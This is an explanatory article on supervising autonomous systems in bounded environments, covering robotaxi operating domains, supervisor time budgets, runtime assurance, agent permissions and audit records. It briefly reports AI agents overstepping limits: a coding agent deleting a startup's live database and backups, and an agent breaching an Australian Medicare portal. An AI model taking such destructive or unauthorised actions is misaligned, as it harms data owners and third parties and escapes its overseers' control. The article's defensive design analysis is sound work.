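# Supervising autonomous systems in bounded environments: records, human supervision, stopping and undoing

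## What supervised autonomy in a bounded environment means

In supervised autonomy, a machine or program acts on its own while people watch it, answer its questions and step in when they must. The environment is bounded if someone has set in advance where, when and on what the system may act. Driverless taxis that keep to a mapped part of a city are the most visible example. Trading programs that must stop after a fixed loss are an older one, and software agents are a newer one. A software agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software. A supervisor is anyone who watches, answers or overrides the system while it runs, whatever their job title.

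The stated conditions make up the system's operating domain, meaning the places, times, tasks, data and permissions within which it may act on its own. Car engineers call this the operational design domain. Following the driving standard SAE J3016, BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the conditions for which the designers specifically built the driving system, including weather, geography, time of day and type of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One car may drive itself only on freeways that are in good repair and not under construction, in slow traffic and fair weather. Another may drive only inside a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A regulator may also have a say in the domain. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing by the largest American robotaxi company, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an enlarged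 domain in November 2025 that included San Diego and Sacramento. For a software agent, the equivalent document lists the databases it may read, the ones it may change and the commands it may issue.

### Supervisors and loops

Engineers have studied this kind of work since the 1960s under the name supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed it for undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare it to managing an office. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better in the next cycle. Their simplest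 case is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

In *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening, which matters because diagnosis takes time. The 1984 report also acknowledges that a supervisor cannot follow everything in a complex system at once, and might not be able to weigh it all even with complete information.

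The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are now more familiar, in large part because of the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classified robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input. The terms carry over to civilian systems with little change. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while a system with a human on the loop acts without waiting and a person can intervene. Legal scholars and engineers use the terms this way in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025 expert seminar.

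These labels describe the human's position, though, and people have argued from the start about how much supervision they imply. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop, if the supervision was so limited that it made no practical difference. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favored such weapons, agreed and wrote that oversight by a "rubber stamp" would not be effective. The US Defense Department's directive blurred the line further by naming "human-supervised" autonomous weapons separately while also including them in its general class of autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2013). In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) grants that the image of the loop is appealing, and suggests that this is partly because people are reassured by finding a place for themselves in or on it.

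### A robotaxi and a maintenance agent

A robotaxi service fits the labels only roughly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. When the driving software meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to an available person, who looks at the scene and sends advice that the software can use or reject. The staff do not otherwise watch the cars. This is remote assistance, in which a person at a distance sends advice or confirmation to a vehicle that continues to drive itself.

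More detail came out in February 2026, when US Senator Edward Markey sent written questions to the main operators. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its staff cannot steer or brake a truck, and that if a truck's request goes unanswered, it makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior Waymo team in the United States handles collisions and the police. Handing a case to that team is an escalation, which means passing a case from the system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority.

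Every company told Senator Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this, so the software may not always reject such advice.

This is closer to human-on-the-loop than human-in-the-loop supervision, since the car normally keeps driving while it waits. But unlike a textbook on-the-loop supervisor, Waymo's staff are not watching, so the car has to detect a problem first.

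The software counterpart is an agent that maintains a company's systems by installing updates, clearing full disks and restarting failed services. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) distinguish such agents from earlier language models by their ability to act on the systems they connect to. The first of their ten principles is least privilege, which means giving the agent no more access than its task needs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a range of delegated authority that runs from recommending, through reversible action with approval, to making changes directly. One agent can work at several points on that range. It might restart a web server on its own, wait for an engineer's approval before altering a customer table, and only recommend buying more storage. An audit trail is often the only way to learn afterwards which of these happened.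 It is a time-ordered record from which others can reconstruct what the system and its supervisors saw, decided and did.

### The time budget

Whether a supervisor can do any good depends first on the clock. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and harm that can no longer be prevented. A person can prevent the harm only if

**detect + notify + wait in queue + understand + decide + act < time budget**

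Detection lasts from the first sign of a problem until the machine or a person registers it. Notification is the time the message takes to reach the supervisor, and the queue is the wait until somebody is free. The supervisor then has to work out what is happening, decide what to do, and have the decision carried out. The time budget for these steps ends at the last moment when action would still help, which may be well before the damage is visible.

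When a supervisor is on the loop, this clock runs while they think, but when they are in the loop, the system waits for their answer. A slow supervisor in the loop therefore only causes delay, provided that waiting is harmless. Waiting is usually harmless for a pending database change, but a car in traffic cannot safely pause for an answer.

Suppose a car is traveling at 65 miles per hour (29 meters per second) when an obstruction comes into view 120 meters ahead. With firm braking on a dry road (7 meters per second squared), it needs about 60 meters to stop. The car covers the other 60 meters in about two seconds, so braking must begin within that time. Waymo gives the median one-way delay between car and staff as 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad, so the network round trip takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. That would leave a person about a second and a half for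 everything else, but Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". Even if the average were short enough, the slower answers could still end in a crash. A faster connection would not solve the problem, because the human response takes up most of the time. Waymo therefore leaves collision avoidance to the car, and the driving group at the 2025 seminar also assumed that time-critical decisions stay with the vehicle.

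**A car already stopped.** Now the same car is stopped at a city intersection because its software cannot settle on a way through. The harm to avoid is a blocked street, perhaps with a fire engine behind the car. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. If two minutes is also the limit here, and detection and notification take 5 seconds, understanding and deciding 25, and driving clear 20, then 70 seconds remain for the queue, which is ample on an ordinary day.

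In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion. The confirmation rule dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. When thousands of signals fail together, requests can wait too long in the queue even if each person answers as quickly as ever. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they can proceed more decisively.

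(Standing still does not always buy minutes. For a car stopped in a live freeway lane, the traffic behind sets the budget.)

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, also erased the backups attached to the database, and that a 30-hour outage followed. The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* relays the details: Railway asked for no confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and broad access tokens let the agent reach the live environment from the test environment.

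Nine seconds is barely enough time for an engineer who already has the right log open. More likely, the supervisor finds out when customers complain. If that takes three hours, the left side of the inequality is more than a thousand times the right, a difference too large for any training program to eliminate.

The time available to undo an action can be extended, however. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway recovered the data after first indicating that it could not, and then applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. With that delay, the engineer who notices a deletion after three hours still has 45 hours to undo it.

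### Prevent, limit or repair

When the sum fits inside the budget with room to spare, as it does for the stopped car on a normal day, a person can prevent the harm, so it makes sense to pay for good alerts and enough staff. When it does not fit, protection against the first damage has to work without a person, as automatic brakes do, or a token that does not open the live database. The supervisor can then limit the harm by keeping other cars off the same road or revoking the agent's access. The supervisor may also be able to repair it through a rollback (returning data or the system itself to an earlier known state) or a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment that nobody can recall.

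Some harms, such as a death or the leak of a medical file, cannot be undone. If the time budget for such a harm is also too short for a person to intervene, and the automatic protection is not good enough, adding a supervisor does not help. The operator can either remove the activity from the domain or knowingly accept the risk.

Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of control. According to Langer and colleagues, effective oversight depends on whether the supervisor can find out what is happening, has the power to change it, has self-control, and has intentions that fit the role. Finding out what is happening and changing it both take time. A supervisor who can do neither in time is on the loop in name only, a position Human Rights Watch described in 2012.

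### What a boundary can and cannot do

Bounding the environment gives more time to respond. If the car from the earlier example is limited to 25 miles per hour, as in the second of Standardland's domains, the same obstruction at 120 meters leaves about ten seconds instead of two.

A boundary also makes the safety case finite, because developers can list the situations the system must handle. Guidance from the University of York calls for developers of an autonomous vehicle to show that it operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they cannot show enough safety, they may have to narrow the conditions further. That option doesn't exist for a car meant to drive anywhere, because the situations it could meet cannot be listed. Within a boundary, an operator can also survey in advance where cars can pull over,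 or check which databases have a separate backup, to prepare the fallback state, which is the condition a system enters when it cannot safely continue (called the minimal risk condition in driving). Zhu and Cai similarly argue that, in software and laboratories, a system that runs only approved procedures behind interlocks may deserve more trust than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted access to networks and credentials.

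A boundary cannot keep conditions inside it from changing. Waymo's service areas are mapped and approved, but The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars keep meeting situations there that they have no set response for. Freeway construction is the best-documented example. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. The closures were planned, so somebody knew about them beforehand. Waymo's recall notice attributed the events to software that sometimes failed to recognize the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

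The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. According to Waymo, none of them caused a collision or an injury.

Excluding construction zones from the operating domain would not have solved this, because the exclusion works only if the car can detect that it has reached one. That is the second of York's three requirements. Remote assistance does not solve the problem either. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not request help, so the detection step never finishes, and the staff on duty may learn of the problem only when somebody else reports it.

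The boundary did make a quick remedy possible. California barred the cars from its freeways starting November 11 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere, having allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept working on city streets. At the end of November there was still no software fix for the closed-lane problem, and the recall remedy for all 4,488 vehicles was a smaller operating domain.

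## Set the limits of operation and enforce them

California could remove freeways from Waymo's operating domain at short notice partly because the permits already describe the domain by road type. A limit is much harder to tighten quickly if nobody has written it down in terms that can be checked.

### Writing the domain down

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for deploying driverless vehicles, requires a maker to identify the intended domain, list the conditions in which its vehicles cannot drive reliably, and describe what a vehicle will do if it meets one of them anyway. The maker needs new approval to add an area, a road type or a vehicle model, change the operating hours, remove a condition from the list of exclusions, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. An application for an ordinary car must be based on at least 25,000 test miles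 in the intended domain.

Approved domains vary widely in how much they exclude. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), Mercedes-Benz could deploy its system on certain freeways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour, but not on flooded highways or in heavy smoke, dust, fog or snowstorms. Waymo's entry lists cities and counties and covers all speeds and hours, in "All rain, fog, and other conditions". Auto Rental News' *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) describes the company's narrower first driverless test permit, for roads of up to 65 miles per hour, with cars equipped for fog and light rain.

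The Mercedes entry is more cautious in most ways, but every condition it excludes commits the maker to building a car that can detect that condition. Waymo's entry excludes fewer conditions, so it involves fewer of these commitments, but its software has to handle whatever weather occurs.

A table is enough for a first draft. This one is for a fictional robotaxi service, and its last column lists what would prevent or detect a breach.

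| Item | Limit | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 40 square miles of mapped city | Position against the map |
| Roads | Paved streets signed at 45 mph or less; no freeways or ramps | Route planner, which holds no other roads |
| Speed | 45 mph | Limiter separate from the driving software |
| Hours | 5 a.m. to midnight | Dispatch clock |
| Weather | Visibility of 150 meters or more; no snow, ice or standing water | Car's sensors and a weather feed |
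| Excluded scenes | Construction zones, closed lanes | Cameras, lidar and the city's list of closures |
| On leaving the domain | Pull out of the traffic lane, stop, call remote staff | Fallback software |

Some rows are more reliable than others. A map can show whether a street is a freeway, but if a crew closed a lane ten minutes ago, the closure may not be on any map or list, and the cameras and lidar have to detect it.

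Tools and permissions define a software agent's limits of operation, as roads and weather define a vehicle's. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank an agent's reach on five levels. At the lowest, the agent works only on text it is given. The next three levels add, in order, safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, and changes that are easy to reverse, such as a draft note that a caseworker can amend. At the highest level, the agent makes changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments and final filings. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorized it, so a manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recall.

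They also argue that the less often a person corrects an agent, the less it should be able to change. For example, an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries can run almost unattended because it cannot alter any official record.

Here is a specification for the maintenance agent from the previous section, which restarts servers on its own and asks before altering customer data.

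| Item | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read logs, restart listed web servers, propose changes | No other tools installed |
| Data | System logs and metrics; customer tables only through an approved change | Database account |
| Credentials | Full access to the test system; a live-system token for restarts only, valid for one hour | Cloud provider's access control |
| Network | Monitoring server and internal software store | Firewall |
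| Spending | $50 a day | Hard cap on the account |
| Rate | 10 restarts an hour, one server at a time | Gateway between agent and servers |
| On a refused command | Log it; after three refusals, cancel the token and alert an engineer | Gateway |

Spending and rate limits are easy to overlook because they don't forbid anything in particular. They matter because they tie the damage to the time budget:

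**worst loss = actions per hour × loss per action × hours until somebody notices**

Suppose an agent may issue 20 refunds an hour of up to $100 each. If its supervisor needs three hours to notice that the refunds are going to the wrong people, the company loses at most $6,000. Without the rate limit, the agent could empty the account in that time.

### Stated and enforced limits

An operator can state a limit to the system or enforce it from outside. A line in an agent's instructions such as "Never change the live database" is a stated limit. The language model processes that line along with the rest of its input, and whether the limit holds depends on how the model interprets it when it acts. The limit is enforced if the agent's account has no permission to write to the live database, because the database then rejects the command however the model interprets its instructions. A reader can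 tell which kind a limit is by asking whether anything outside the model would block an attempt to cross it.

Stated limits are still useful. They can cover rules that no access-control system can express, such as "don't restart anything during the sales demonstration", and an agent that knows its limits wastes less time on commands that will fail. But they are a poor way to prevent irreversible actions.

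In a car, the distinction is less clear because the same company usually writes both the driving software and the checks on it. California requires the maker to certify that its vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the domain. The rule is worded as an enforced limit, but the maker certifies its own vehicles. The California DMV can ask for more data and consult outside experts, but it mostly reviews the maker's own safety case.

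California also divides the approval between two agencies. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the DMV decides where the cars may drive, while the commission reviews the plan for protecting passengers. San Diego's transit agency protested to the commission that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power cut. Staff answered that safe operation on the road was the DMV's responsibility and approved the plan in August 2026, nine months after the DMV had approved the larger domain. Anyone judging an operating domain should therefore find out which body examined which risk.

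### Runtime assurance

A permission is either there or not, but many physical limits depend on what the system is already doing. Steering left is harmless in the middle of a lane and dangerous at its edge. Runtime assurance enforces limits of this sort by surrounding a controller that nobody has fully verified with simpler parts that engineers can verify. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and which Sha (2001) explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It repeats the following cycle many times a second:

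1. The unverified controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts every state the system could be in by the next check if the command goes ahead, with an allowance for sensor error and disturbances.
3. The monitor compares that prediction with the recoverable region, meaning the states from which a backup controller can still keep the system safe.
4. If the whole prediction lies inside the region, the command goes through.
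5. If any of it lies outside, the backup controller takes over, and it normally keeps control until the system is well inside the region again.

The recoverable region is smaller than the safe region. A car one meter from a wall at 60 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, so it is still in a safe state, but no brakes can keep it there. With R for the recoverable region and T for the time between checks, the switching condition is

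**switch if any state reachable within T lies outside R**

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup controller and the switch, but they don't have to prove anything about the unverified controller. This makes the design appealing to people who want to use machine learning in machines that can kill people. Sha's own, older example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the 747.

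A driverless truck in a freight yard shows what the condition costs. The truck must not cross a painted line. It is moving at speed v, can brake at rate b, and might at worst accelerate at rate a until the next check. The monitor has to brake as soon as the distance d to the line satisfies

**d ≤ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b**

The first two terms give the distance the truck covers before the next check, and the last gives the stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. At 10 meters per second, with a = 2, b = 4 and ten checks a second, the monitor has to take over at 14 meters from the line. With only one check a second, it has to take over at 29 meters. If the yard is sometimes wet and this halves b, a monitor that makes ten checks a second and always assumes wet ground takes over at 27 meters, which is 13 meters earlier than necessary on dry days.

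Choosing when to switch is the central trade-off in runtime assurance. Switching early protects against errors in the model of the brakes, but it makes the machine slower and less useful, and people tend to disable safeguards that keep interrupting them. Switching late preserves performance but leaves less room for wrong assumptions. Better measurement makes the trade-off easier, because a truck that can sense its tires' grip doesn't have to assume poor grip on a dry day.

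The best operational record comes from fighter aircraft. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft will hit the ground unless it recovers immediately, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The unverified controller here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. In 2016 a student over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive that followed. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The designers ranked not causing harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, so the system takes over very late, and pilots have had little reason to turn it off.

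This system has advantages that other applications lack. The terrain is fixed and mapped, engineers understand the physics of an F-16 well, and one maneuver works in nearly every case. A robotaxi's recoverable region depends on pedestrians, cones and other cars, which the monitor has to detect before it can predict anything. If the monitor relies on the same perception software as the controller, a single perception error can make both wrong.

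With software agents, the backup is usually trivial because a gateway can refuse the command. The hard part is knowing what a command will do, since a short script can have effects that no simple monitor can predict. A practical gateway therefore lets through a short list of commands whose effects are known, and sends everything else to a person or to a disposable copy of the system.

### Noticing that the domain has ended

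A system can detect some limits almost exactly. A car can compare its position with a map and the time with a clock, and a gateway can count an agent's restarts. The car can judge the weather by measuring how far the lidar still gets clear returns or how much the wheels slip. To detect construction zones, floods and police officers, it has to recognize what it is looking at.

Engineers can add a more general alarm. One kind compares the scene with the stored map and goes off when, for example, a lane marking is missing. Another measures how much the scene differs from the software's training data. Both require a threshold. A low threshold makes the car stop for harmless things like an unusual billboard, but with a high one the alarm misses dangerous conditions that look ordinary, such as a flooded road, which can look much like a wet one.

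Waymo met that condition on April 20. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, describes an empty car that came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall of 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026) describes the defect as software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the software registered something about the road, though not that the road was impassable. Waymo changed its operations on the day of the incident.

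Conditions that the system cannot recognize are hard to handle, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one neither falls back nor asks for help. Even if a fleet's software recognizes 99 percent of the 500 closed ramps it passes each week, five cars a week drive in. A second source could catch nine in ten of those misses and reduce the number to one car every two weeks, but only if it fails for different reasons than the first. A road agency's list of planned closures might meet that condition, but another camera running the same software would not. California's rules point toward using such a list, since they require a process for continually updating maps as the physical environment changes, taking reliable public information into account when appropriate.

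### California's freeway restriction

The November 2026 restriction followed an earlier attempt to fix the same problem. CBT News reports that on May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into live freeway construction areas. Waymo's field safety committee restricted freeway driving. In June, the company recalled 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA acknowledgement, 2026). The cars began returning to freeways at the end of July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). By then, Waymo had updated the software to handle emergency closures and construction better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

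About two months later, the closed-lane incidents resumed. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the two that the DMV cited. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic behind them, a maneuver called a traffic break. Rivers writes that the car briefly went onto the shoulder. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

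Three cars that make a mistake at the same road closure count as three incidents, but they are closer to one error repeated, because cars with the same software tend to misread the same cones in the same way. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, and some would probably have noticed the closure. A fleet operator can make use of the cars' similarity by closing the road to all the others after the first car's error, but somebody or something has to recognize that error within minutes.

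The DMV acted on November 11 after finding that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present. A department spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions for the May 18 incidents, so the department was also judging a remedy that had not prevented further incidents. Federal investigators are also examining whether an earlier Waymo update stopped its cars from passing school buses, as it was meant to.

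The order narrowed Waymo's permits but left them in force. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it applied to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. State rules let the California DMV impose such restrictions immediately when it finds an imminent hazard. It can reduce the fleet, the hours or the domain, or require a person in the car. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

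A ban limited to freeway construction zones would have relied on the cars to recognize those zones, which they had just failed to do, whereas a ban on all freeways needs only a map. The wider ban also rules out open freeway, where the finding showed no comparable problem, so the regulator made the same trade as the monitor that always treats the ground as wet. That trade seems reasonable, given that there were workers on foot and a remedy had already failed.

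Waymo's wider pause included Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. This was consistent, since the cars run the same software in other states. On November 19, Waymo filed two federal recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers closed freeway lanes. The other covers officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for the second problem on November 6.

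Freeways will reopen to Waymo's cars when the company satisfies the DMV that its corrections work. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. If closures that confuse the software are rare, a few weeks of testing without an incident would be weak evidence that the corrections work. After the July return, the software drove on freeways for about two months before the first incident in the new recall.

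### Permissions for software agents

Operators of software agents have three common ways to enforce a domain, and each stops a different kind of failure.

Sandboxing confines the agent's programs to an isolated environment with its own files and, ideally, no open network. If the maintenance agent runs a script that deletes everything it can find, it deletes only the contents of the sandbox. But to work on real servers, the agent needs a connection to them, and the sandbox doesn't protect against what passes through that connection. The isolation software can also have flaws.

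Least privilege limits what the agent may do through such a connection. The maintenance agent's token permits only restarts, so the cloud provider will refuse a deletion. It will still allow a badly timed restart, because permissions constrain the type of action and not the judgment behind it. Permissions also tend to accumulate because engineers grant an extra one to finish an urgent job and rarely remove it, which is a good reason for tokens to expire.

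Separate production credentials keep the test system and the live one apart. An agent that confuses the two, or follows an instruction meant for one while connected to the other, gets an error message. This measure takes the least effort of the three and would stop many accidents in which agents delete production data. It doesn't help once the agent legitimately holds the live credential, or if the agent can read that credential in a file on the test system.

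An operator who can use all three together should, since they fail in different ways. Where the work requires broad reach, Safin and Balta suggest write staging, among other tactics. A staged change is held as a draft or pending record before it enters the official record, which moves the agent's action from the highest level of reach in Safin and Balta's scheme to the one below. The agent can then work more independently, because a mistake can be fixed with an edit instead of a formal cancellation.

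### A boundary that did not hold

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

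The portal's owner had no part in supervising the agent, had not agreed to its operating domain, and could not have switched it off. An agent with an open network connection can reach other people's systems regardless of its specification, so limiting where it may connect protects people who will never see that specification. A firewall with a short list of permitted addresses is a crude limit, like a freeway ban, but it doesn't depend on the agent recognizing whose system it has reached.

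The delay caused separate harm because, for about three months, the people responsible for the portal could not check for themselves what the agent had reached or look for the same weakness elsewhere. Under California's rules for driverless cars, a manufacturer that reports a safety defect to the federal regulator must send the state a copy the same day. A specification for an agent can include a similar rule, specifying who outside the company must be told of a breach and within how many hours.

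## Keep a record that others can trust and use

When the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach, what it could still find out depended on records from three months earlier. An operator can work out what to record by starting from the questions investigators ask after an incident.

| Question | Fields that answer it | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system sense or read? | Sensor data, files and tool results, with time of capture | Vehicle recorder or gateway |
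| Which version ran? | Software, model, map, instructions, settings | Deployment system |
| What did it decide? | Chosen action, main alternatives | The system itself |
| Who or what authorized it? | Rule that applied, approver, credential | Gateway or dispatch |
| What was the supervisor shown, and when? | Screen contents, display time, what the person opened and answered | Supervisor's workstation |
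| What changed in the world? | Movement, altered data, money sent | Wheel sensors, database, bank |

Developers usually log what the system read and decided, because they need it for debugging. They are more likely to leave out the authorization, what the supervisor saw on screen, and the effects outside the system. Without those records, an investigator cannot judge whether the supervision worked.

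For example, a Waymo car slowed down in April and then drove into a flooded road. Its sensor data would show whether the water was visible, and a record of its decision would show whether it braked for the water or for something else. Engineers need to know both because the fix depends on them. The record should also include the software version. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes both before and after a software update, and an engineer who doesn't know which version each car ran can't tell whether the update failed or hadn't reached some cars.

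### Two sample entries

Suppose the maintenance agent from the earlier examples finds duplicate customers in a database and asks to delete them. The gateway writes this:

```
Entries         48213 (request), 48214 (decision), 48215 (result)
Date            2026-12-03, all times UTC
Written by      gateway-2; clock error under 5 ms
Task            T-9071, "remove duplicate customers"; follows entry 48209
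Agent           maintenance-agent 4.7, model build 2026-11-18,
                instructions v31
Had read        result of entry 48209: 311 rows marked "inactive";
                stored copy C-5520
Requested       14:02:11.482  delete 311 rows from table "customers"
Agent's reason  "Rows duplicate existing customers and are unused"
Rule applied    12: changes to customer tables need approval
Shown to        engineer 27 at 14:02:13.010: summary, 20 sample rows,
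                link to full list; screen copy C-5521
Engineer        opened sample rows 14:02:41; did not open full list
Decision        14:02:58.214  approved
Credential      token 5512, table "customers" only, expires 14:12:00
Executed        14:02:58.630 to 14:02:59.907
Tool's reply    "success, 311 rows"
Database log    311 customers deleted; 1,904 linked orders deleted
Restore point   S-772, kept until 2027-01-02
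Previous hash   9f2c...e1
This hash       41ab...07
```

The tool's reply omits the 1,904 orders that the database deleted automatically along with the customers. The engineer approved within 45 seconds without opening the full list, but the list contained only customers, so reading it would not have revealed the orders. The summary was at fault, and making it count linked records would fix the problem.

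The gateway records the request before it executes anything. If it wrote a single entry at the end, a crash halfway through could leave a deletion with no record of who asked for it.

The second entry comes from a robotaxi's remote-assistance session:

```
Session         RA-20261203-0417, all times local
Car             112, driving software 8.3.1, map of 2026-12-02
Place           Pine St at 4th Ave, westbound; inside operating domain
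Trigger         van blocks lane; two possible paths, neither preferred
Car's state     stopped, hazard lights on; sensor data D-7719
Request sent    08:41:07.2
Assigned        08:41:11.0  assistant 58, certified for path advice
Shown           08:41:11.5  front and left cameras, both paths drawn in;
                images 0.3 s old; screen copy V-88102
Answer sent     08:41:18.9  pass on the left
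Received        08:41:19.1
Car's response  discarded; car had chosen the left path itself
                and moved off at 08:41:18.2
Outcome         passed van at 08:41:26; no contact, no hard braking
Escalated       no
Clock error     car under 10 ms; workstation under 50 ms
Previous hash   c07d...5a
This hash       e813...9c
```

A shorter entry with only "advice: left" and "car went left" would make it look as if the assistant made a decision that the car made. If the car had hit a cyclist, readers of that entry would have blamed the assistant. This situation is common. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone answers.

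### Recorders in cars and aircraft

Ordinary cars already carry event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data such as speed and braking. Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work for the British government, that the recorders typically capture only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no data.

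UN Regulation 157 requires more. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the person in the driver's seat remains available to take over. Each such car must have a data storage system for automated driving. In MarkLines' copy of the version in force since 2023, the events to log include:

- switching the system on or off, and how the driver did it
- a request for the driver to take over, and the reason
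- the start and end of an emergency maneuver
- a fallback stop
- a detected collision or a severe failure

Every entry has the date, the time to within one second, and a means of identifying the software version. Investigators must be able to read the entries after a crash and without the car's main power. The system can't be switched on unless the recorder works, and if the recorder fails during a drive, the system must ask the driver to take over. Operators of software agents could adopt the same rule by having the gateway refuse any command it cannot log.

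The regulation sets no retention period. It leaves the availability of the data to national law and lets new entries overwrite the oldest when the storage is full. A footnote mentions a proposal for 2,500 timestamps, to correspond to six months of use at about 14 a day.

These entries show who was driving and when that changed, but not what the cameras saw. Newer rules require more. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which also require a data store, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, applies to vehicles from cars to buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* adds departures from the operating domain to the list of events, along with continuous vehicle and sensor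 data around a trigger such as a collision. In April the working group on recorders agreed to make images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after (GlobalAutoRegs has the proposal). At 65 miles per hour, a vehicle travels about 200 meters in the seven seconds before the trigger.

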